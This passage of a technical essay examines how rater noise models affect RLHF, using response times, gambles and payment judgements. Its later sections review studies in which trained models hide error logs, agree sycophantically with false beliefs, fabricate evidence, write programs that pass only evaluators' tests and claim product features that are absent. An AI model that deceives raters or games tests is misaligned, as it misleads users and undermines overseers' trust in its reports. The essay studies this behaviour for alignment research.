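A decisive dataset would use triples of responses to the same prompt and have each person compare every pair in a triple many times. Some triples would contain near-copies and others unrelated responses. The repeats would be days apart and show each pair in both orders, and a few would change something irrelevant, such as the formatting. Raters should also be able to leave the choice to chance, which would separate deliberate randomizing from error. *Measuring Decision Confidence* did something similar by asking people how confident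 they were in a choice and, separately, with what probability they wanted to receive each option.

Testing the model on one person would be laborious. Suppose that in the standard example, with gaps of 1.386 and 0.405, A and B are near-copies whose log-odds are inflated by a factor of 1.37. The person would have to judge each of the three pairs about 320 times before the discrepancy reached two standard errors. Most people would remember their earlier answers long before then, so their answers would no longer be independent. A practical study would instead collect perhaps ten or twenty answers per pair from each of several hundred people, estimate returns separately for each person, and test whether the same departures from the model recur across people.

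It would also need pairs on which people almost never err. In the earlier example of such a pair, telling the logistic curve from the normal one took about 40,000 answers, but a constant rate of slips would be easier to detect. Suppose people pick A over B 99.3% of the time, and B over C just as often. Under the model, this means a gap of about 5 in each pair and 10 between A and C, so people should err on A versus C about once in 22,000 answers. If they also press the wrong button once in a thousand answers whatever the options, 10,000 comparisons of A with C should contain about ten errors instead of one or none.

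## Can other evidence show how strongly people prefer?

If error rates depend on more than value, a learner needs other evidence of how strongly people prefer one response to another. This evidence could be their choices between gambles, the time they take to answer, or their direct estimates of how much better one response is.

### Choices between gambles

Filan suggested the first of these in the AXRP interview. Suppose a learner wants to compare the two faults from the earlier example, an obvious spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice, whose corrections raters choose about equally often. It offers a rater either a certain correction of the spelling mistake or a gamble, which corrects the medical advice with probability p and otherwise changes nothing. The rater takes the gamble at p = 10% and refuses it at p = 1%. By repeatedly trying the middle of the remaining range, the learner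 finds that the rater is indifferent at 2%. If the rater values a gamble at its average return, then

value of the spelling correction = 0.02 × value of the medical correction,

so the medical correction is worth 50 times as much. About ten questions are enough to narrow p from the full range to a tenth of a percentage point, if the rater never errs.

The learner can allow for raters' errors without knowing how the errors are distributed. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) describes a 1951 experiment in which Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee repeatedly offered people bets. They assumed that a person was indifferent to a bet they accepted about half the time, and worked out utilities from those points. This method requires only that people choose each of two equally good options half the time. The link function can differ from pair to pair. Ordinary comparisons would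 then reveal only the order of the returns, but with gambles the order is enough to show how strongly people prefer one option to another, as the lottery theorem of Skalse and colleagues shows.

The new assumption is that people value gambles at their average return, and they often don't. In a version of Maurice Allais's 1953 problem, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Removing an 89% chance of $1 million from both options in the first choice gives the second, so no set of values fits both answers. People seem to value certainty itself, which would make the spelling correction look more valuable than it is.

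Another departure works in the opposite direction here. In 1992, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used choices between money gambles to estimate how much weight people give each probability. On their curve for gains, a 2% chance counts like one of about 8%, and a 90% chance like one of about 71%. For a rater who follows that curve, indifference at 2% means the medical correction is worth about 12 spelling corrections, not 50. People also tend to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, so the answer may depend on whether the question is about repairing the medical advice or about not breaking it.

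Economists can cancel an unknown probability weighting by keeping the probabilities the same across comparisons. Suppose a rater is indifferent between a coin toss that yields A on heads and D on tails and one that yields B on heads and E on tails. The rater is also indifferent between B on heads with D on tails and C on heads with E on tails. In both cases, the difference on heads offsets the same difference between D and E on tails. The gap between A and B therefore equals the gap between B and C, whatever weight the rater gives to heads, as long as heads always brings the better outcome. This method is hard to apply in RLHF because it requires finding five responses for which both indifferences hold.

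Tests of how people treat risk can also depend on the noise model. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a 2000 study in which David Buschena and David Zilberman analysed one dataset in two ways. The data favoured alternatives to expected utility when they assumed that errors had the same spread for every pair of gambles, but no alternative improved on expected utility when they let the spread vary.

Measured attitudes to risk are not very reliable either. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2023), in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, review evidence that results vary between methods and when the same person repeats a test. Garagnani had earlier found that several established tests predicted people's choices no better than assuming that everyone maximises their average payoff. Using gambles in RLHF remains mostly a proposal, and *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* lists it as future work.

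### How long people take

People usually decide faster when one option is clearly better. Psychologists often explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person collects noisy evidence about two options until it favours one strongly enough. Let d be the difference in value, G(A) − G(B). The balance of evidence starts at zero and moves randomly, drifting towards A at an average speed of d. The person chooses A when the balance reaches a, or B when it reaches −a. A more cautious person has a higher a, and so waits for more evidence.

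The resulting choice probability is σ(2ad), which is the Boltzmann model with β = 2a. The model also predicts the average decision time. If a choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as −1,

average choice = tanh(ad), and average time = (a/d) × tanh(ad),

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Dividing the first by the second cancels the curve:

d = a × average choice / average time.

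The result is linear in the difference in value. The table uses a = 0.5, which makes β equal to 1.

| Difference in value | Picks A over B | Average time, compared with an exact tie |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.405 | 60% | 99% |
| 1.386 | 80% | 87% |
| 6.91 | 99.9% | 29% |
| 13.8 | 99.9999% | 14% |

The two small differences produce nearly equal response times, so it is mostly the choices that tell them apart. Choices are almost identical for the two large differences, but one response time is half the other. Response times therefore help most with strong preferences, where error rates are least useful.

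Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, build a training method on this formula. It first makes rough estimates of the reward and the average time, then fits the reward again with a penalty designed so that small errors in those estimates have little effect. They prove that, for rewards that are weighted sums of features, the error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when the fit uses only choices, and much more slowly with their method. Their method also did better in a test with a dataset of about 500,000 AI-generated images. But they simulated both the choices and the times with the drift-diffusion model, so the test assumes that people follow that model and shows only how much the method helps if they do.

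Response time also includes reading time, which the learner has to subtract. Suppose a rater takes four seconds to decide an exact tie. The second and third differences in the table then take about 3.5 and 1.2 seconds, and the formula correctly gives a ratio of five between the larger difference and the smaller. If the learner mistakes two seconds of reading for decision time, the ratio falls to 2.9. Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often treat this extra time as constant for images, but that for language it may depend on the text. Two chatbot responses can differ in length by several paragraphs.

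The model also requires the evidence to be equally clear for every pair. With enough repeated answers, choices and response times can distinguish a cautious rater from one with strong preferences, because caution and strong preferences both make people more accurate, but only caution makes them slower. But a subtle medical error produces slow and unreliable answers, just as a trivial difference does. If the noise in the evidence varies from pair to pair, the learner can't tell these two cases apart.

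### Using only the order of response times

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2021) assume much less than a full drift-diffusion model. They assume that a person's perceived difference between two options varies from one occasion to the next, and that a larger perceived difference means a faster answer. Their first theorem requires the errors to average zero but does not otherwise restrict their distribution. Under this theorem, if a person has chosen A at least as often as B within every time limit (one second, two seconds, and so on), the person must value A at least as much as B.

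This guards against the lopsided errors in the earlier example based on Haile and colleagues, where a rater picks the worse option, A, 80% of the time. On those occasions A seems better by less than 1, and on the others B seems better by about 7. The rater would choose B faster than A, so B would lead at short time limits and the learner would not conclude that A is better. It wouldn't learn that B is better either, because A would lead at long time limits.

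If errors are symmetric, response times can also rank two options that the person has never compared. The learner compares each with a third option, R, and finds the time by which the person has chosen it over R in half of all trials. Because the perceived difference exceeds the true one in half of trials, this is the response time that the true difference would produce. Suppose a person chooses A over R in 80% of trials and B over R in 90%, but has chosen A in half of all trials by two seconds and B only by three. The shorter time shows that the person prefers A to B, even though they choose A over R less often. The error distribution can differ between the two pairs, but a given perceived difference must produce the same response time in both.

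Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani tested this method on two datasets in which people made the same risky choices repeatedly. It correctly predicted 76% and 72% of choices it had not seen. Standard models, which assume a particular utility function and error distribution, predicted at most 60% and 59%. Their published version of *Time Will Tell* (2021) also reports 81% for snack choices. But when Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani assumed that errors have the same distribution for every pair, in order to predict exact choice shares, the method lost its advantage over standard models. The extra assumption lets the learner infer more, but it brings back part of the noise model and seems to make the method less accurate.

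Better measurement may also show that no returns fit people's preferences, because those preferences contain cycles. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used response times to separate genuine cycles from those that arise by chance, and found that a substantial proportion of the cycles in two datasets were genuine.

### Response times from mixed raters

Response times can also distinguish crowds whose choices look the same. In the earlier 70–30 crowd, a minority strongly prefers B, but the choices look as if everyone slightly preferred A. Under the drift-diffusion model with β = 1, the minority would answer in a fifth of the time a tie takes. The crowd's average time would be 71% of the time for a tie, compared with almost 100% if everyone slightly preferred A.

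Applying the simple formula to the pooled averages still wrongly favours A, by 0.07. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, 2026) instead convert each answer into a number before averaging. The number is positive for A and negative for B, and its size depends on how long the rater took. They choose the sizes so that any rater's numbers would average to the difference in value between A and B for that rater. The average over the crowd is then the crowd's average difference in value, which here correctly favours B by 2.3. This works even if every rater answers once and anonymously. In principle, it removes the distortion that Gölz and colleagues proved unavoidable with choices alone.

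The method relies heavily on the fastest answers. With the boundary at 0.5, an answer given in a tenth of the time a tie takes counts as a preference strength of about 18, and one given in a twentieth of the time counts as about 38. If one rater in a hundred clicks on the first response in a twentieth of the time without reading, the estimated average moves by almost 0.4. The method can estimate the boundary from the data, but that estimate also depends mainly on fast answers and requires all raters to share the same boundary. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between people and over time.

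They tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later, to recover the average weights that people gave to money and delay. With 5,000 answers, the cosine similarity between the estimated and target weights (1 means the same direction) was about 0.998, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for a standard Bradley–Terry fit. The improvement is small because the standard fit was already close. The target was an average of Bradley–Terry fits to each person's choices, so the experiment tests the correction for mixed raters but not whether the logistic curve is right.

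Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use response times to help a model adapt to new people from a few examples. Their real data came from 42 people who chose between gambles, each with an equal chance of one of two foods. A version of GPT-2 was given 16 choices by a new type of person and then predicted others. Its accuracy was 70.5% with response times and 63.1% without them. With only four examples, the figures were 60.5% and 58.1%. Sun and colleagues caution that response times may be hard to collect reliably in practice.

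*ResponseRank* makes this easier by using only the order of times within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by one rater. If a rater takes 1.2 seconds over one pair and 2.3 over another, the method trains the reward model to give the first pair the larger reward gap. A rater who is slow on everything therefore causes no problem. In simulations where raters differed in speed, the method matched a standard Bradley–Terry fit while using 61% to 83% as much data.

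The response times did not help with real judgements of chatbot answers. The researchers used MultiPref, a dataset from 227 crowd workers with four judgements of each pair of answers, and scored the reward models on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2. They suggest that the times were uninformative because raters also had to rate specific qualities and justify their choices. Ranking pairs by whether the rater had called the preference clear or slight raised the benchmark score by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Ranking them by how many of the four raters agreed raised it by 3.0 points.

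The agreement among four raters is a rough choice probability, so the most successful signal was close to the one that the Bradley–Terry model already relies on. But *ResponseRank* uses it only to rank the gaps. It still can't distinguish a weak preference that everyone shares from a strong disagreement.

### Asking people directly

The most obvious approach is to ask people how much better one response is than another. Ordinary rating scales don't quite measure this, because a rating of 5 need not mean five times as much as a rating of 1. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* instead asks raters for the most money they would pay to get the better response rather than the worse one.

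The paper's case for this begins with an impossibility theorem that builds on the earlier trade-off between a medical question and a poem. Any algorithm that learns only from ordinal answers must select the same model for both people and will fail one of them. A second theorem shows that enough accurate payment judgements always identify the best available model. The first theorem assumes that each answer correctly reports which response is better, so it doesn't contradict exact recovery from Boltzmann-rational errors.

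Five raters gave payment judgements on more than 25,000 pairs of responses. Reporting an amount took them roughly 6% to 10% longer than only choosing between the responses. In one pair, the better response explained data structures and the worse one was an error message, and a rater valued the difference at 6.34. In another, both responses correctly explained the term "nuclear family", and the difference was valued at 0.13.

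The paper also presents the distribution of these amounts as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, because it is more peaked than a logistic curve and has thinner tails. This argument doesn't work because the model assumes logistic errors on each pair but doesn't restrict how the gaps vary from pair to pair. A better test is whether the amounts predict a separate judgement. In 401 cases, raters compared two simple models that differed on only three prompts, and also judged the responses to each prompt.

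| Training data | Chose the model the rater preferred | When the two methods disagreed (48 cases) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment amounts | 90% | 92% |
| Choices only | 83% | 33% |

(The last column adds up to more than 100% because a rater could like both models equally.)

The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on the real judgements. On new pairs, the model picked the preferred response 51.6% of the time when trained with the amounts raters would pay and 51.1% when trained with choices alone. When each pair was weighted by the amount a rater would pay, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. Training with amounts was better where the responses differed in substance (47.2% against 44.8%) but worse where they differed in style (55.6% against 66.7%). It also raised the win rate against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 3.8% to 5.9%. The amounts therefore seem to have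 changed which pairs the model got right more than how many it got right, as intended.

Payment judgements bring in assumptions about money. The theorem requires each extra dollar to have the same value to a rater, whatever they have already spent. The raters didn't pay real money, so the paper relies on earlier findings that hypothetical and real payments usually don't differ much. It also divides each rater's amounts by their standard deviation so that a rich or generous rater doesn't dominate. This treats all raters as having equally strong preferences overall. In the Pell Grant example, the low-income students care more, so this scaling could remove some of the difference that matters.

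### Does the noise model disappear?

None of these methods works without assumptions about error, though some need much weaker ones than exact recovery does.

| Evidence | What the learner no longer needs | What it has to assume instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gambles | The same curve for every pair | Even splits between equally good options, and a known attitude to risk |
| Drift-diffusion times | A known level of caution | Equally clear evidence for every pair, and known reading times |
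| Order of times | A particular error distribution | Faster answers mean larger perceived differences |
| Payment amounts | Any link between error rates and value | Errors that average out, and a constant value of money |

The last method differs most from the original noise model because it doesn't infer strength of preference from mistakes. Like ordinary comparisons, it can still fail when raters miss something important. A rater who overlooks a dangerous medical error won't reliably prefer the corrected answer and won't offer much to get it.

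A direct comparison would collect repeated choices, response times, gambles and payment amounts from the same people about the same responses. It would use each method to estimate the value of several corrections, then to predict which of two bundles a person prefers, such as three spelling corrections or one medical correction, but not how often they would choose it. The bundles would be certain and free, to avoid favouring gambles or payment amounts. In the experiment with three prompts, the two methods disagreed in 12% of cases. At that rate, about 830 bundle choices would produce 100 disagreements, enough to detect if one method is right in 60% of them.

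Researchers could test whether a method still depends on the noise by changing how easily people notice a fault without changing its importance. They might put the same dangerous sentence at the start of a short answer for some raters and near the end of a long one for others. Error rates and response times would probably change. If the gambles and payment amounts changed just as much, those methods would have the same problem. If the gambles and payment amounts stayed the same after raters had read both answers carefully, those methods would be measuring something that error rates can't.

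## Which failures survive a wrong noise model?

Lang and colleagues expect that if RLHF fails when the learner knows exactly how people err, it will do at least as badly with real people. Whether that follows depends on how the proof uses the noise model. If the model only limits what the learner can infer from people's answers, a less convenient kind of noise won't help the learner. If it determines which reward RLHF learns, different noise produces a different reward, which may happen to be better.

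### Limits on what answers can reveal

In the CUDA example, a rater can make the same choices whether successful installations with error messages switched off and with them left on have rewards of 30 and −10 or of 10 and 10. This holds under Boltzmann noise and any other noise, as long as the returns affect the rater's answers only through V, the value the rater assigns to each log. The rater's choice probabilities may follow the normal curve, β may differ for every pair, and the rater may favour whichever log comes first or be less careful in the afternoon. The learner still can't tell the two sets of rewards apart, because V and the rater's habits are the same under both.

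Response times and payment amounts don't help either if they depend on the returns only through V. Anyone who knew V and the rater's habits could simulate all of this evidence without knowing which set of rewards was true.

Only half of Theorem 5.2, which describes what a learner can't determine even when it knows the rater's beliefs, therefore depends on the noise model. Under any such noise, the learner can't detect changes to the returns that average to zero under each of the rater's beliefs. The other half, which says the learner can determine everything else up to a constant, relies on inverting a known curve. If the curve is unknown, there may be more ambiguity than the theorem implies, but never less.

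The argument fails if errors depend on the hidden facts. Suppose one rater in a hundred opens the agent's command history and sees whether it switched off error messages. The two successful installations have identical logs, so the other raters split evenly between them. If the true rewards are 30 and −10, the rater who checks the history almost always picks the first, and its overall share rises from 50% to 50.5%. About 40,000 answers would be enough to detect this. The learner succeeds here because some raters see more than the model assumes, even though a developer might have treated their odd answers as noise.

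A rater's doubt can also reveal information. From the rater's point of view, a successful log is a gamble when the rewards are 30 and −10, but not when both are 10. Suppose the rater compares it with a log worth 8. A confident rater with β = 1 picks the successful log 88% of the time. If doubt halves β, the share falls to 73%. A learner can use this difference only if it has a correct model of how doubt affects errors. Otherwise, a smaller gap in value could explain the 73% equally well.

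### What RLHF learns under another curve

Standard RLHF fits a Bradley–Terry model whatever the raters are really like, and it doesn't extract all the information in their answers. Knowing what the best possible learner could infer is therefore not enough to predict what RLHF will do.

Suppose all raters share the same values V and the same link function F, so that P(a over b) = F(V(a) − V(b)). F can be any curve that always rises and treats the two options symmetrically. Suppose also that every pair is equally common, the data are unlimited and the reward model can give each response any score. The best fit then ranks responses by Borda count, their average win rate. Because F always rises, if V(a) > V(a′), then F(V(a) − V(b)) > F(V(a′) − V(b)) for every b, so a has the higher average win rate and gets the higher score.

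The fit keeps the apparent values in the right order but gets the gaps between them wrong. The same proof works if some responses are more common than others, provided developers draw the two responses in each pair independently from one pool. Because the order is preserved, an AI system that can bring about any trajectory with certainty will still choose the one that looks best to the rater.

The order of outcomes from best-looking to worst is often enough to determine which behavior scores higher, even when the outcomes are uncertain. In the first CUDA case, the successful log looks better than silence, and silence looks better than an error message. Hiding errors leads to success or silence, while honest logging leads to success or an error message with the same probabilities. Hiding therefore scores higher under every curve that preserves the order. The same reasoning determines the result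 in three of the four cases that Lang and colleagues tested.

| Case | Standard RLHF picks | Effect of a different shared curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CUDA, p = 0.5, p_hide = 0.5 | Hide errors | None, since silence looks better than an error |
| CUDA, p = 0.1, p_hide = 0.9 | Log errors | None, since an error looks better than silence |
| NumPy, p = 0.5, p_default = 0.9 | Stop | None, since the silent log looks best of all |
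| NumPy, p = 0.5, p_default = 0.1 | Verbose setting | Can matter, since the choice depends on sizes |

In the last case, the verbose setting produces either a visible success, which the raters value at 4, or an error, which they value at −1. Stopping produces a silent log, which they value at 0.5. With the right curve, RLHF prefers the verbose setting to stopping once success is more than 30% likely. If the raters pick at random on one comparison in ten and the three logs are equally common, the fitted gaps change and the threshold rises to about 35%. At a success rate of 32%, RLHF would then stop, even though the verbose setting is better than stopping, both in the raters' judgment and in fact. RLHF does not choose the default setting, which is the best of the three, under either curve.

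When sizes matter, the classification in Theorem 4.5 can fail too. The theorem applies to policies that look at least as good as the best one, and a distorted fit may select a policy that looks worse. For instance, even if raters see everything, a wrong noise model can still lead RLHF to select a policy that takes a bad gamble. This failure is neither deceptive inflation nor overjustification, because the raters don't overestimate or underestimate anything.

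If β varies between pairs, even the order of the responses can change, because a response that looks better no longer has to win more often against every rival. In the first CUDA case, the three logs look worth 11 (success), −2 (silence) and −4 (error). Suppose raters find error messages hard to interpret, so that β is 0.1 for any pair that contains one and 1 otherwise.

| Log | Against success | Against the other log | Average win rate |
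| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silence | Almost 0% | 55% | 27% |
| Error message | 18% | 45% | 32% |

The fit now scores the error message above silence, so RLHF picks honest logging, the best policy. The AI system is more honest because these raters are less reliable than the Boltzmann-rational ones. The example shows that RLHF can fail under generous noise and still succeed under worse noise, though it would be unwise to count on this.

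### Sycophancy, and a prediction that reverses

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to endorse a user's belief even when the belief is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace it from raters' choices to the reward and from the reward to the trained model. Their last step needs no noise model. With the usual drift penalty of weight k, training multiplies the probability of a response with reward r by e^(r/k), up to a common factor. So for a given prompt,

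new odds of agreeing = old odds × M(agree)/M(correct),

where M is the starting model's average of e^(r/k) among responses of each kind. If the starting model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time and every agreeing response scores 0.5 more than every correction, it agrees 41% of the time after training with k = 1 and 76% with k = 0.25.

When training pressure is weak, the direction of the change depends only on which kind of response has the higher average reward. Under strong pressure, rare responses with very high rewards can dominate. Suppose 30% of responses agree with the user and each scores 1, while 1% of corrections score 10 and the rest score 0. Under weak pressure (k = 10), agreement rises slightly. Under strong pressure (k = 1), it falls to about 0.5% because training concentrates on the few corrections that score 10.

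Shapira and colleagues use the noise model to predict the reward from raters' preferences. For every pair of an agreeing response and a correction, they take the log-odds that raters favour the agreeing response, then average over all pairs. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, this average equals the gap in average reward between agreeing responses and corrections. The same holds for any other link function if raters and the learner both follow it and its inverse replaces the log-odds.

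The predicted direction can depend on the curve. Suppose 70% of agreeing responses beat corrections 80% of the time, and the other 30%, perhaps because they flatter the user absurdly, win only 3% of the time. Agreement then wins 57% of comparisons overall. But on the logistic curve, its average reward is 0.07 lower than that of correction, because the heavy losses outweigh the more frequent mild wins. On the normal curve, its average reward is 0.02 higher, measured on that curve's own scale.

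Their Lemma 9 shows that the prediction can also reverse when no Bradley–Terry model fits the raters. Responses a and b agree with the user, and c and d correct the user. The starting model produces b 50% of the time, c 30%, and a and d 10% each. The table gives the share of raters who prefer the agreeing response.

| | Against c | Against d |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 41.4% | 12.6% |
| b | 35.6% | 98.0% |

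The average log-odds, weighted by how common each pair is, favour agreement by 0.316. But when Shapira and colleagues computed the best Bradley–Terry fit, the average reward was 0.066 lower for agreement than for correction. A developer who relied on the average log-odds would therefore expect light training to make the model more sycophantic, when it would actually make the model less so.

The discrepancy comes from the 98% entry, whose log-odds of 3.9 outweigh the other three entries. The fit instead has to match the overall share of these comparisons that agreement wins, which is only 48%. The example is contrived, since raters also prefer d to c 94% of the time, completing a cycle in which b beats d, d beats c and c beats b. Shapira and colleagues prove that the prediction holds when the fit is close enough. With shares as extreme as 98%, however, their bound guarantees the direction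 here only if the fitted shares are within about 0.6 percentage points of the true ones on average.

Shapira and colleagues' experiments tested reward models that were already trained, so the results don't depend on how raters err. The prompts were factual questions to which the user added a wrong suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with instructions to agree with the user and 64 with instructions to correct the user, then scored them with three public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score.

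Shapira and colleagues then had another model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement got a higher reward and fell on the others. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version before it. They warn that the two sets of instructions may have produced different styles as well as different opinions, and they didn't control for length or warmth of tone.

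The results don't show why raters favoured agreement. Raters may share the user's misconception, which resembles the mistaken beliefs in Lang and colleagues' model, or they may know better and still like a supportive answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, because they are more likely to hold the mistaken belief. The remedy Shapira and colleagues propose, which works in either case, subtracts just enough reward from agreeing responses to keep the rate of agreement at its starting level. It requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief.

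### Proofs of failure and proofs of success

A proof that no learner can succeed is stronger if the learner is given extra information, but a proof that some learner succeeds is weaker, since the success may depend on that information. Theorem 4.5 concerns one particular procedure that uses its information badly, so it is neither kind of proof.

Exact recovery is a proof of success, and so is the result that a learner with perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs can infer NumPy's value. If β can differ between pairs, however, that learner can infer only that the silent log looks better than some logs and worse than others, not by how much.

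A learner's errors can matter even when its average accuracy is excellent. In a summary of a paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Lukas Fluri and colleagues ask when an accurate reward model guarantees a good policy. Their example is a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. Suppose one in 10,000 training examples is a harmful answer in an odd style, such as with cat emojis instead of spaces. A reward model could overrate these answers by the full range of the reward and still have an average error of only 0.01% of that range. Reinforcement learning may then train the chatbot to use that style all the time.

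Fluri and colleagues prove that, for any fixed level of average error, training on a learned reward can fail whenever some bad policy stays almost entirely within behaviour that the training data rarely cover. If the data cover all behaviour, a small enough error guarantees a good policy, but the rarer the least common behaviour is in the data, the smaller the error must be. Exact recovery assumes zero error, so it avoids this problem. The theorem doesn't depend on how raters err, and a wrong noise model is only one possible source of the error. Fluri and colleagues stress that this is a worst-case result, and that nobody yet knows how much it contributes to RLHF's problems in practice.

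### Models trained to win approval

Experiments can test, without assuming any noise model, whether approval diverges from truth. In an influential early study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to judge whether the results were correct. Judges had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The last column of the table covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

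| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong answers that judges accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

The models hardly became more accurate. Judges put in about as much effort as before, and slightly more on programs. After training, the models fabricated more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote programs that passed the judges' own tests but failed the full set of tests. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled judges far less often.

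In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with the question-answering setup. The reward model never saw the passage. The language model saw only its beginning, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The language model learned to give the same answer letter almost every time and argue for it.

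Chandna and colleagues then repeated the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model and the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they left out the same text again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the study with human judges.

Wen and colleagues replied, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long text. That is a reasonable way to study evaluators with a limited view, but it doesn't explain why the language model didn't have the passage either. In Lang and colleagues' theory, the AI system has the correct information and could act on it, whereas a model that can't find the right answer has little to gain except by sounding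 persuasive.

The programming result is more relevant here. Its training signal was whether a program passed the two simplest tests. The signal ignored the other tests, and the model exploited that. Noise can't be the reason, because the signal had no random error. Chandna and colleagues found cut-off text here too, in roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

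*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) varied what the evaluator knows. A chatbot advises a shopper who can't see the products' features. A simulated evaluator then compares two conversations, either immediately or after learning what the shopper bought and whether it met the shopper's requirements. With immediate judgements, satisfaction rose during training while the benefit to shoppers fell below zero, meaning they would have been better off buying nothing. When the evaluator saw outcomes first, both rose. The same pattern appeared for restaurant recommendations and course advice, and the chatbot trained on the later judgements also served people better in an online study.

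*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), by nearly the same team, examined what the chatbots trained on immediate judgements told shoppers. The table shows how often one of these chatbots claimed that the cheapest product had the feature the shopper wanted.

| What the chatbot knew | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
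| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Tests of the model's internal probabilities suggested that it had largely stopped reporting the facts, but hadn't become much more confused about them. This is close to deceptive inflation, because the shopper overestimates the product and the claim earns a better rating. But the study used models from the *RLHS* experiments, so it adds detail about the same training and isn't an independent replication.

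In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people with different personalities chose between two messages, and the model learned from the one most of them preferred. Training ignored the size of the majority, so it involved no link function. The simulated people saw the messages but not the product descriptions, biographies or news stories the messages were based on.

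In these results, winning approval and misleading people often go together, but not always. Across the two models and five measures of harm, the harmful behaviour became more common in nine of ten cases. The exception was disinformation in one model's social media posts, which fell from 7.8% to 5.5% even though the posts also became more popular. The other model's rate rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Real people preferred one trained model's sales pitches 56% of the time, but its rate of misrepresentation had only risen from 2.3% to 2.6%, so most of its new appeal must have come from something other than false claims.

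### Separating a limited view from noise

Most of these studies can't show that the harm comes from what raters fail to see. The same results could come from a shared taste for confident prose, disagreement among raters, or flaws in the reward model that people don't share. *RLHS* comes closest, because the same simulated evaluator judged both with and without seeing the outcome. But seeing the outcome probably makes the evaluator more consistent as well as better informed. Someone who has just learned that a television isn't 8K will almost always condemn the promise that it was, while someone who has only the sales pitches may find it hard to choose between them.

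A better experiment would separately vary what raters can see and how noisy their answers are. An AI system could write programs and report on how well they work, with full access to the test results. Some raters would see only the report, and others would also see the test results. Within each group, one model would learn from single answers and another from the majority answer of 15 raters. If each rater has a 70% chance of preferring the report that looks better to people who see the same information, a majority of 15 will prefer it 95% of the time. Using the majority answer reduces noise but can't make up for information that none of the raters see.

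The raters who see the test results will probably agree with one another more often. To remove that advantage, the researchers could reverse some of those raters' answers at random until the two groups are equally consistent. All four models would start from the same point and move equally far from it in training.

If the limited view causes the false reports, majority votes won't remove them, but showing raters the test results will, even with some answers reversed. If random error is the cause, majority votes should remove them without raters seeing the results. False reports in all four conditions would suggest a shared bias, such as a preference for confident reports over accurate ones. New raters with the same view should also compare the final reports with those from before training. If they don't prefer the final reports, the model has learned to exploit errors in the reward model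 rather than to mislead people.
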